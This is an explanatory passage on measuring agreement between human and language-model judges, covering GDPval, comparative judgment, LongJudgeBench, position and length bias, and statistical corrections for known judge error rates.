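The simplest way to handle a disagreement is to average the scores. Many examinations also send a text to a third reader when the first two differ by more than a set amount. This catches some careless marks, but if both readers overlook the wrong battery figure in the bus report and give similar scores, the report won't go to a third reader.

Readers can also discuss the text. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees independently reviewed copies of the same papers. Reviewers gave first scores, read the authors' replies, talked to one another and then gave final scores. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586, so discussion barely brought the independent panels closer together. Some authors complicated the result by replying only to the more favourable committee. Fifty papers had comments on only the higher-scoring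 copy, though only two of those papers were eventually accepted.

Discussion can improve a decision without improving agreement, because one reader may have found a mistake that the others missed. It is safest for readers to score the text independently before they discuss it and revise their scores. Agreement statistics should use the first scores, because readers may agree after discussion if someone produced evidence or if someone gave in, and the final scores look the same either way.

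### Experts comparing professional work

The main verdict in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is a choice between two pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals grade work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, each in their own field. Graders saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one by a human professional and the rest by AI models. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt.

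To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a verdict H as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

When one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. On this measure the experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Two graders choosing at random, each picking the options at the same rates as the other, would agree at least 50% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is at most 0.42. When other experts re-rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead.

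The experts may have disagreed partly about which qualities matter most. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, and was particularly good at layout and appearance. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Graders who gave more weight to accuracy could have ranked these two 2025 models the other way round. The comparison also wasn't fully blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

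Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so the grader's improvement over chance was roughly three quarters of a second expert's. The 65.7% figure excludes 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably.

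The average overstates agreement on the stronger systems. Agreement was highest on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The automated grader did worse on the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models often favour their own answers. They still recommend human experts as the main graders.

### Comparative judgment

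GDPval's pairwise choices produce a win rate for each model. Comparative judgment uses such choices to give every text its own score. A program fits the Bradley-Terry model to them:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Here π_i is the strength of text i. With r as the natural logarithm of π, this is the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. If w_ij is the number of times judges preferred text i to text j, the program looks for the strengths that make the following sum as large as possible:

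Σ w_ij ln(π_i / (π_i + π_j))

Suppose judges prefer report A to report B in 8 of 12 comparisons, and report B to report C in 8 of 12. The odds are two to one each time, so the model gives A, B and C strengths in the ratio 4:2:1. It then predicts that A would beat C in 80% of comparisons, although no judge has seen that pair. Comparative judgment therefore doesn't require judges to compare every text with every other one. The scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any report is good enough to act on unless the organiser includes some reports of known standard.

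Supporters claim that comparative judgment is more reliable than rubric scoring because people find it easier to compare two texts than to score one. It also removes differences in severity between judges, though this benefit can be small. In the NeurIPS 2014 figures, severity accounted for 0.24 of a total variance of 2.79, or about 9%. Removing it raises the reliability of a single reviewer from 0.46 to 0.50. Most of the disagreement remains, because a judge who prizes elegant prose will still choose the more elegant report.

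High reliability in comparative judgment also depends heavily on the number of readings. If each of 100 reports as long as the bus report appears in 10 comparisons, judges make 500 comparisons, which require 1,000 readings. At 21 minutes per reading, that takes 350 hours, although judges may skim a report they have already read. Two rubric readers per report would take 70 hours. If a single reader's rubric score has a reliability of 0.46, the average of ten would have a reliability of 0.89. A fair test has to give both methods the same amount of judges' time, so it can't compare ten judgments per text with one or two rubric scores.

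Some programs choose the next pair adaptively, matching texts whose current scores are close. This requires fewer comparisons but can exaggerate reliability. Two equally good texts may get different scores early on by chance, and if the program then never pairs them, the gap remains. Random pairing avoids this problem.

Comparative judgment probably works best for short texts and for qualities that are hard to describe in a rubric. Long reports take much more time to compare, and the judges' choices don't show whether a report lost because of its facts or its prose. The claim that comparative judgment is more reliable than rubric scoring is plausible when the rubric is used by one untrained reader, but much less so when it is used by a trained panel that spends the same number of hours.

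### Carelessness or different values

The Bradley-Terry model puts all texts on a single scale, which can hide a disagreement about values. Suppose three careful readers rank the same reports. One values correctness most and ranks them A, B, C. Another values coverage and ranks them B, C, A. The third values prose and ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each report wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength, as it would on average if the readers had chosen at random.

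Agreement coefficients also don't separate error from differences in preference. Diederich and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in grades to "error" or individual preference, without distinguishing the two. The variance that Cortes and Lawrence call subjective opinion is what remains after accounting for shared quality and severity, so it includes misreadings and lapses of attention as well as opinions.

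One way to separate them is to have readers mark some texts again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier marks. If a typical reader's marks correlate at 0.31 with other readers' marks and at 0.70 with the reader's own earlier ones, then about 31% of the variance is shared, 39% is a stable personal view, and 30% changes from one occasion to the next. More time and concentration could reduce that 30%. They would do little to change the personal view, although some of it may be a persistent misunderstanding that training could correct.

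Another way to study why committees disagree is to ask their chairs. After NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews for the 203 papers on which two committees had disagreed, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. People are reluctant to admit mistakes, so carelessness may be more common than 7% suggests. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

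According to the chairs' comments, the committees sometimes disagreed about how much a contribution was worth, and sometimes one had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. A reader who overlooked the error in the bus report's figure for winter range should change the mark, since anyone can check the figure against its source. But readers can't settle whether clear prose makes up for a missing section on the grid connection by checking a source. If one reader gives a 4 on that question and another gives an 8, reporting both marks with the reasons is more informative than reporting an average of 6, which neither reader believes.

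Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and having the committee agree in advance how to combine the scores. Individual reviewers then no longer choose the weighting, though they may still disagree about each criterion, as the Korean marks show. Cortes and Lawrence also advise against removing subjective opinion altogether. If all reviewers share the same mistaken idea of a good paper, they will reject unfamiliar kinds of paper every time, whereas reviewers with different tastes will accept some of them.

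## Using a language model as judge and checking it against people

Experts in *DEER* took an hour and a half on average to evaluate one AI-written research report. The benchmark's automatic evaluation, which includes checking citations, costs between $0.50 and $1 per report. A developer can therefore score thousands of reports, but the scores are only useful if they are close to those careful readers would give. This agreement varies so much with the task, the model and the instructions that each use of a model judge needs its own check against human scores.

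### The procedure

1. Fix the rubric, the prompt and the exact version of the model.
2. Collect human verdicts on a sample of texts that played no part in choosing or adjusting the prompt. At least two people should judge each text independently.
3. In pairwise judging, show the model every pair in both orders.
4. Compare the model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with one another, using the same texts and the same coefficient.
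5. Repeat the check after any change to the rubric, the prompt, the model or the kind of text.

The held-out sample in step 2 is needed because the prompt that scores best during development may have done so partly by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all have a true QWK of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.05 on the sample used to choose between them. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.69 on average, but it will score only about 0.60 on fresh texts.

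Step 4 matters because an agreement figure means little by itself. GDPval's automated grader, for example, looks much better when its agreement figure is compared with the experts' agreement with one another.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it for 21 models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short chatbot answers. Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignores order would choose the first answer exactly half the time. The researchers defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the proportion of times a model chose the first answer. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

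Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means that swapping the order reversed the verdict on at least 38% of pairs. The true share could be higher because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If a judge picks whichever response comes first on 20% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 20%, its position bias is zero even though order decides 40% of its verdicts. The share of reversed verdicts is therefore worth reporting too.

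Running a judge repeatedly in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a position bias of 0.125, both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. They gave nearly the same verdicts every time, including the ones that depended on order.

When the judge reverses its verdict after the two texts are swapped, evaluators usually call the pair a tie or average the results. This stops position from favouring either system, but the judge then provides no information about that pair.

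Norman and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with people's on MT-Bench. The models matched the human choice on 79–85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, though that can't explain all of it, because with two equally common options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, and the kappas probably include them, which would account for the rest of the gap. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking how each study treated ties.

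A model that judges well on one benchmark may not do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 models by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Both benchmarks use short answers, so neither shows how well a model would judge the bus report.

### Agreement on essays

Scoring student essays, which are longer than chatbot answers, has a large literature of its own. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK values from 38 of them ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and correlations from another 22 ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Most of the QWK values were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70, a level ETS researchers have recommended for automated scoring.

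Li and colleagues didn't calculate a pooled average because the studies reported different kinds of numbers. Some gave only their best result, others an average, and others a range over dozens of combinations. A pooled average would partly reflect these differences in reporting.

Differences in model ability, prompts and datasets all contribute to the spread. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, so the low values are weak evidence about newer models. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the combination of model, prompting method and dataset.

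Disagreement among readers limits how closely a model can agree with any one of them. If two readers' marks correlate at 0.31, as they did in Diederich's study, even a model that perfectly captured what readers have in common would correlate with a single reader at only √0.31 = 0.56. To do better, it would have to learn that reader's personal tastes. A low correlation between model and reader can therefore mean that the model is a poor judge or that the human marks are inconsistent, and we can tell which only by comparing it with the agreement between human readers.

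Li and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be higher when studies used GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5, when they used detailed rubrics and example essays, and when they used standard datasets such as ASAP. They treat these as impressions because few studies varied one factor at a time. The ASAP essays have been public since 2012, so some models may have seen them in training.

These studies provide little evidence about judging facts, because 55 of the 65 used essays written as language-learning tasks and only seven used essays that tested knowledge of a subject.

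### Agreement on long reports

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which tests model judges on long texts. Its 1,944 instances come from six datasets. The texts average about 9,250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 7,000 English words. The average was below 450 tokens in the seven earlier benchmarks the paper lists.

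The study tested eight judges in four settings. In the first, the judge had only a plain prompt. In the others, it also had a rubric, a reference such as a correct answer or an expert-written report, or both. For most tasks, accuracy is the share of text pairs on which the judge's preference matches the human preference. For the reasoning task, it is the share of final answers that the judge correctly labels as right or wrong. The table gives averages over the eight judges.

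| Task and dataset | Mean tokens | Prompt only | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 18,013 | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Research reports with original layout (RealDeepResearch) | 10,131 | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Structure of scientific surveys (SurGE) | 28,758 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Content of scientific surveys (SurGE) | 28,758 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
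| Creative writing (WritingPreferenceBench) | 3,509 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Correctness of reasoning tasks' answers (VerifyBench) | 3,053 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Insight in medical reviews (MA) | 4,764 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The next table breaks the results down by judge. It leaves out creative writing, which has no references, so that all four columns cover the same tasks.

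| Judge | Prompt only | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 47.4% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |
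| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |

Even the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, was wrong about a third of the time. "Thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, lowered Qwen3-32B's average in every setting. Chen and colleagues didn't test any Claude or Gemini models. In Norman and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two best judges of short answers on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, so stronger judges might do better on long texts too.

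Most of these tasks have no directly comparable human figure. On the Chinese research reports, the experts' agreement with one another was 68.4%. The 70.8% that the judges reached with a rubric may therefore be close to the practical limit, although agreement may have been calculated differently for the two figures.

### What counts as chance

Chen and colleagues compare their overall average of 56.4% with a random baseline of 50%, but 50% is the right baseline for only some of the tasks. They count a tie as correct only when the judge and the people both call one. If people call ties on a share t of pairs and the judge does so on a share s, unrelated verdicts will match with probability

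ts + (1 − t)(1 − s)/2

If people never call ties and the judge calls them on 30% of pairs, chance agreement is 35%. If both call ties on 20% of pairs, it is 36%. A judge can therefore agree with people on less than 50% of pairs and still do better than chance.

This probably happened on the RealDeepResearch reports. With only a prompt, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy of the eight judges, at 35.4%, but the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.35. A judge that usually reversed the human order would have had a negative correlation, so many of its misses were more likely ties, which are common when a judge gives round scores. Some may have been failed outputs, since Chen and colleagues counted refusals and overlong inputs as errors.

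When a judge labels answers as right or wrong, the baseline accuracy depends on the proportion of each. If 70% of the answers are wrong, a judge that calls every answer wrong will be 70% accurate. The baseline is simplest for creative writing, where the dataset leaves out pairs that people scored equally, so chance is 50% as long as the judge always makes a choice.

### When the order decides the verdict

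Chen and colleagues also measured how often a judge with only a prompt reversed its preference when the order was swapped. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, it ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without thinking to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

When a judge changes its verdict after the two texts are swapped, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so these pairs pull its accuracy towards 50%. We can use this to work out how accurate the judge was on the remaining pairs. On creative writing, ignoring ties and failed outputs, GPT-4o-mini was right on about 55% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, and Kimi-K2.6 on about 57%. Kimi's verdicts changed with the order far less often, but on these remaining pairs it was hardly better at predicting which story people preferred.

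### Why extra guidance can lower accuracy

A reference helped most when the judge had to decide whether a final answer was correct, raising average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. With the right answer in the prompt, the judge mainly has to check for a match, which is much easier than assessing a report. Rubrics helped most on the Chinese research reports, perhaps because the experts had scored those reports on four stated dimensions, so a rubric could list what they were looking for.

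In other cases, guidance sometimes lowered accuracy. A rubric reduced it from 58.1% to 49.4% on survey content. When Qwen3-Max already had a reference, adding a rubric reduced its accuracy on survey structure from 82.1% to 49.6%. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the causes, but found that some prompts exceeded the model's input limit, especially those with both a reference and a rubric. Even without guidance, the four surveys on each topic total 115,000 tokens on average.

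Another plausible reason is that the rubric gives weight to qualities the human readers cared little about. And a reference report is only one good way to answer a question, so a judge that compares every report with it may mark down one that takes a different but equally good approach. Developers should therefore test a new rubric or reference on human-scored texts before adopting it, as they should when changing the model.

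Guidance also doesn't help if the judge mistakes a broad discussion for an answer. One request in LongJudgeBench was for a way to simulate an external electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. A response of about 12,000 tokens covered the software and its commands at length but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

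Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each dataset by length. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer in three datasets but not in the other three, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

### More criteria, less agreement

A longer rubric can also make model judges less consistent with one another. In *DEER*, five models scored 45 research reports under four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. Two experts scored every report for comparison.

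| Instructions | ICC, one model | ICC, mean of five | Pairs ordered as the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score overall quality | 0.48 | 0.82 | 68% |
| Add five dimensions | 0.37 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Add detailed rubric items | 0.38 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Add expert guidance for each task | 0.56 | 0.87 | 84% |

The models agreed with each other less when they had to score separate dimensions, and the detailed items did little to restore that agreement. But their agreement with the experts on pairs of reports rose from 68% to 77% when the dimensions were introduced, so the dimensions seem to have improved their verdicts.

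The figures for five models are high because the models' scores are averaged. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.48 for one judge implies 5 × 0.48/(1 + 4 × 0.48) = 0.82 for the mean of five, which matches the reported figure. *DEER*'s published quality scores come from a single model, GPT-5.2, so the 0.56 for one model is more relevant to them than the 0.87 for the panel.

The expert guidance lists what a good report on the question should contain. For the bus report, it might require the costs to include a bigger grid connection at the depot. Guidance may have improved both kinds of agreement because it supplies knowledge the judge would otherwise need to have. But for every task, one expert has to write the guidance and a second has to review it.

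With guidance, the models put 84% of pairs in the same order as the experts' average, while the two experts agreed with each other on 79%. This isn't evidence that the models were better judges, because the gap is about two of the 45 pairs and the average of two experts is easier to match than one expert.

### Comparing the model with individual experts

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, avoided that problem by comparing a model with individual experts. They used GPT-5.5 to judge machine-learning reports written by an AI system, and tested whether its choices resembled those of people. They recruited 50 people with relevant graduate degrees or expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

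The model matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. It also agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%, so the model may agree with an expert no more often than another expert does. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work, and that company sells research tools.

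The experts' low agreement matters more for anyone who wants to use such verdicts. Their 58% agreement is only eight points above chance for a choice between two reports. With five experts per pair, that rate also means a judge who always sided with the majority would match between 72% and 78% of the individual choices. The model was not far below that limit, yet its verdicts conflicted with about a third of the experts' choices.

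### Models and the majority view

High agreement among models can hide disagreement among experts about a text. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and three leading models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All six had the question, the official grading rules and the official answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among the models and 0.36 among the examiners.

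Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 15 answers. The 95% intervals are 0.54 to 0.91 for the models and −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners. Almost all of the gap comes from three answers to one question. On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners.

The three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that justified it. The grading rules allow up to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover missing citations. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

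Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the test to 26 models. Of these, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5 points, and none consistently scored them as low as the strict examiner did. The researchers conclude that the models converged on the majority reading and missed the minority one.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The three leading models gave the disputed answers 5.9 on average, about midway between the average of all three examiners (5.1) and that of the two lenient ones (6.9). The models may have adopted the lenient reading or just avoided extreme marks. Three answers and one strict examiner are also too little evidence for a general rule about minority views.

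The study still shows a weakness in the usual way of choosing a judge. A developer who picks the model that agrees best with a panel's average will tend to reject any model that shares the minority's reading, even if that reading is reasonable.

### Testing whether a model can replace a reader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test for comparing a model with individual people. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts.

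The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's marks, and the model's, with the marks of everyone else. Let ρ_model be the share of texts on which the model is at least as close to the others as the omitted person is. Let ρ_person be the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Texts on which they are equally close count towards both. The model beats that person if the data show, at the chosen level of significance, that

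ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

Here ε makes the test easier for the model to pass, because the model is cheaper and quicker than people. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing model judges by their average ρ_model over all the people.

When the sample is small, the model may have to do better than the omitted person to pass, despite the allowance ε. For example, if there are 80 reports, ε is 0.1, and the model and the person are equally close on a quarter of the reports, the model has to be about six percentage points ahead, even before the correction for several tests.

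Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. With so many tried, some could have passed by chance, so the chosen combination should pass again on new texts before anyone relies on it.

The test rewards closeness to other people's marks, which can be misleading when people disagree. On one of the disputed Thai answers, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, and two of the models gave 5.5. If closeness is the root-mean-square distance from the other examiners' marks, 5.5 does better than each examiner's mark, although the closest mark any of them gave was 7. The test also can't detect a bias that the model and the people share.

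The original test assumes that the same people judge all the texts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this assumption. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group gets worse. About 100 texts are often enough.

### Correcting for known errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how many reports in a large set are acceptable, provided its error rates are known. Sensitivity is the share of good reports that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad reports that it fails. One minus the specificity is the false positive rate. If θ is the true share of good reports, the share p that the judge passes will be

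p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of reports, and it passes 90% of good reports (its sensitivity) and fails 60% of bad ones (its specificity). The corrected estimate of the share of good reports is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 60%. If 600 of 1,000 reports are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 160 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 700. The correction doesn't show which 160 of the passed reports are bad, so it is useful for comparing systems but not for deciding whether to trust a particular report.

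In practice the error rates come from a sample that people have also judged, and this adds uncertainty. If people checked 100 reports and found 60 good and 40 bad, the 95% interval around the estimate of 60% would run from roughly 44% to 76%, even if the model scored 1,000 reports. Having the model score more would barely narrow the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains how to calculate such intervals and how to divide the human checks to make them as narrow as possible.

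The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how well the judge separates good reports from bad. If it is close to zero, the judge passes good and bad reports at nearly the same rate, and the correction becomes useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator also magnifies any mistake in the error rates, including mistakes caused by measuring them on one system and applying them to another.

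Suppose 60% of a second system's reports are also good, but its errors are harder to detect, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The judge now passes 74% of reports instead of 70%. If the developer keeps using the old error rates, the corrected estimate rises from 60% to 68%, which doubles the false gain from 4 percentage points to 8. Only a new human check of the second system's reports would reveal the error.

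## Testing for length bias and correcting it

Length bias is a tendency to favour or penalise a text for its length beyond what its content merits. A correlation between length and score doesn't prove length bias, because longer reports often get higher scores and often deserve them. If the bus report had another 600 words on the grid connection, for example, it would be better, and a judge would be right to raise its score.

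Examination marks have the same problem. Long essays tend to get higher marks than short ones, but students who know more also tend to write more in the time allowed. The pattern alone can't show whether markers reward knowledge or length.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) mentions two similar correlations from academic reviewing. Authors at a 2012 computer-vision conference rated longer reviews of their papers as slightly more helpful. In another study, published articles that had received longer reviews were later cited more. The longer reviews may have been better, or they may only have looked more thorough.

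Two tests help to separate the effect of length from that of content. In a padding test, the researcher adds words to a text without adding content and checks whether the score changes. The other test uses pairs of texts for which people have already identified the better one, and compares the judge's accuracy when the better text is longer with its accuracy when the better text is shorter.

### Padding a text

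Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised padding test on people at NeurIPS 2022. They chose one review from each of ten papers and made a longer version of it by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out the text of multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers, none of whom had handled the paper, to rate either the original or the padded version.

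The original reviews averaged 3.73 out of 7, and the padded versions averaged 4.29. If we pick one rating at random for each version of a review, the padded version has the higher rating 64% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

Goldberg and colleagues used a separate set of ratings from the same conference to estimate how much reviews vary in quality, as evaluators see it. They found a variance of 0.581, which is a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so the 0.56 points gained from padding equal about three quarters of a standard deviation in quality.

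The evaluators also rated four criteria on five-point scales, and padding raised all four ratings. The coverage rating rose most, by 0.83 points, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. The other increases were between 0.25 and 0.37 points. An analytic rubric therefore doesn't prevent length bias, and a criterion such as coverage may even encourage it, because a judge in a hurry can mistake length for completeness.

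The experiment used only ten reviews, and the ratings had no consequences for anyone. Each evaluator saw only one version. Someone who compared the two side by side might have noticed the repetition and preferred the original, so the result applies more directly to pointwise judging than to pairwise judging.

Padding tests of model judges go back to MT-Bench in 2023, which reported that the judges tended to favour longer answers even when the extra text added nothing. Results for later judges are mixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The intended verdict was always a tie. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one.

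| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of these scores can be as high as 0.14. The two negative scores may therefore be due to chance, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for chance to explain. One passage in the paper says that the bias was negative for every model, but the paper's figures contradict this. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges need to be tested separately.

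A score near zero could also come from a judge that ignores completeness. Soumik tested for this with 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of these pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore seem to reward extra text when it completes an answer, but not length itself.

The weak point of any padding test is the assumption that the extra words add nothing. An answer that has nearly tripled in length may well include a useful explanation or a new mistake. Even pure repetition wastes the reader's time, so a judge who slightly marks down a padded report may be right. The padding should also leave formatting and tone unchanged, since those can affect the verdict.

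### Comparing accuracy by length

The second test needs no new text. The length-bias gap, which Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define, is

gap = accuracy when the better text is longer − accuracy when the better text is shorter

Suppose a judge picks the better text in 85% of the pairs where that text is longer and in 55% of the rest, a gap of 30 points. If the better text is longer in 70% of the pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 55% = 76%. On a balanced set, where the better text is longer in half the pairs, the judge's accuracy is 70%.

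The 76% is less impressive than it seems, because always choosing the longer text would be right on 70% of the same pairs. In the balanced set, the longer text is better in only half the pairs, so that rule would do no better than chance. The bias is also easier to see there, because the judge chooses the longer text in 65% of pairs.

Estimating the gap takes more data than estimating overall accuracy, because the gap is a difference between two estimates and one group is often small. If the 76% came from 200 pairs, the shorter text would be better in only 60 of them, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 16 to 44 points.

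A judge with no preference for length could still show a gap, because pairs in which the better report is longer may be easier to judge. In those pairs, the better report may cover whole topics that the other leaves out. When the better report is shorter, the difference may be a subtle error that any judge could miss. A padding test is useful here because it adds length without changing the content.

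The gap also depends on the people who labelled which text was better. If they favoured long texts, a judge that shares this preference will have little or no gap. A judge without the preference may have a negative gap, because it will disagree with the labels mainly where people chose a longer text that wasn't really better.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) provides 1.3 million human preferences that can serve as labels for such tests. Each preference is between answers to a question that needs a detailed explanation, and many come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. On a test sample, three model judges matched the human choice 68–69% of the time, and when they didn't, they tended to choose the longer answer.

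| Judge | Chose the longer answer, people chose the shorter | Chose the shorter answer, people chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

Jahan and colleagues call GPT-4o and Gemini biased towards length and Llama nearly balanced. Their error counts aren't enough to show that unless we also know how often people preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o's 419 mistakes and 69.4% accuracy imply about 1,370 pairs. If people preferred the longer answer in 60% of them, GPT-4o was right on 79% of those pairs and 55% of the rest, a gap of 24 points. If people preferred the longer answer in only 40%, the two accuracies are 69% and 70%, and there is no length bias.

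### When length stands in for something else

Long answers usually contain more explanations and details, so judges who seem to prefer length may actually prefer detail. Zou and colleagues tried to separate the two preferences using questions about images. They call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding facts or context. GPT-4o decided which of two answers was more informative, but it did not see the image and so could not check either answer against it.

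Zou and colleagues then calculated the same kind of gap, with "more informative" in place of "longer". On one benchmark, this gap was 59 points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it was larger than the length-bias gap in every comparison. When they made the two answers equal in length, the informativeness gaps shrank only to 45 and 34 points.

GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark was 66%, and the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs. Together with the 59-point gap, these figures imply that GPT-4o was right on about 85% of pairs when the more informative answer was better and only about 26% when it was worse. If the set had equal numbers of both kinds of pair, its accuracy would fall to about 56%, close to the 55% or so that Zou and colleagues report for the judges they rebalanced.

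The answers in this study were much shorter than a report, and written reports don't come with an image that a judge could ignore. But the same problem could easily arise with the bus report. Saying that the buses lose 30% of their range in winter is more informative than saying that the trials don't settle the question, even if the figure is wrong and the second statement is right. Giving every report the same word limit wouldn't stop a judge from preferring the figure.

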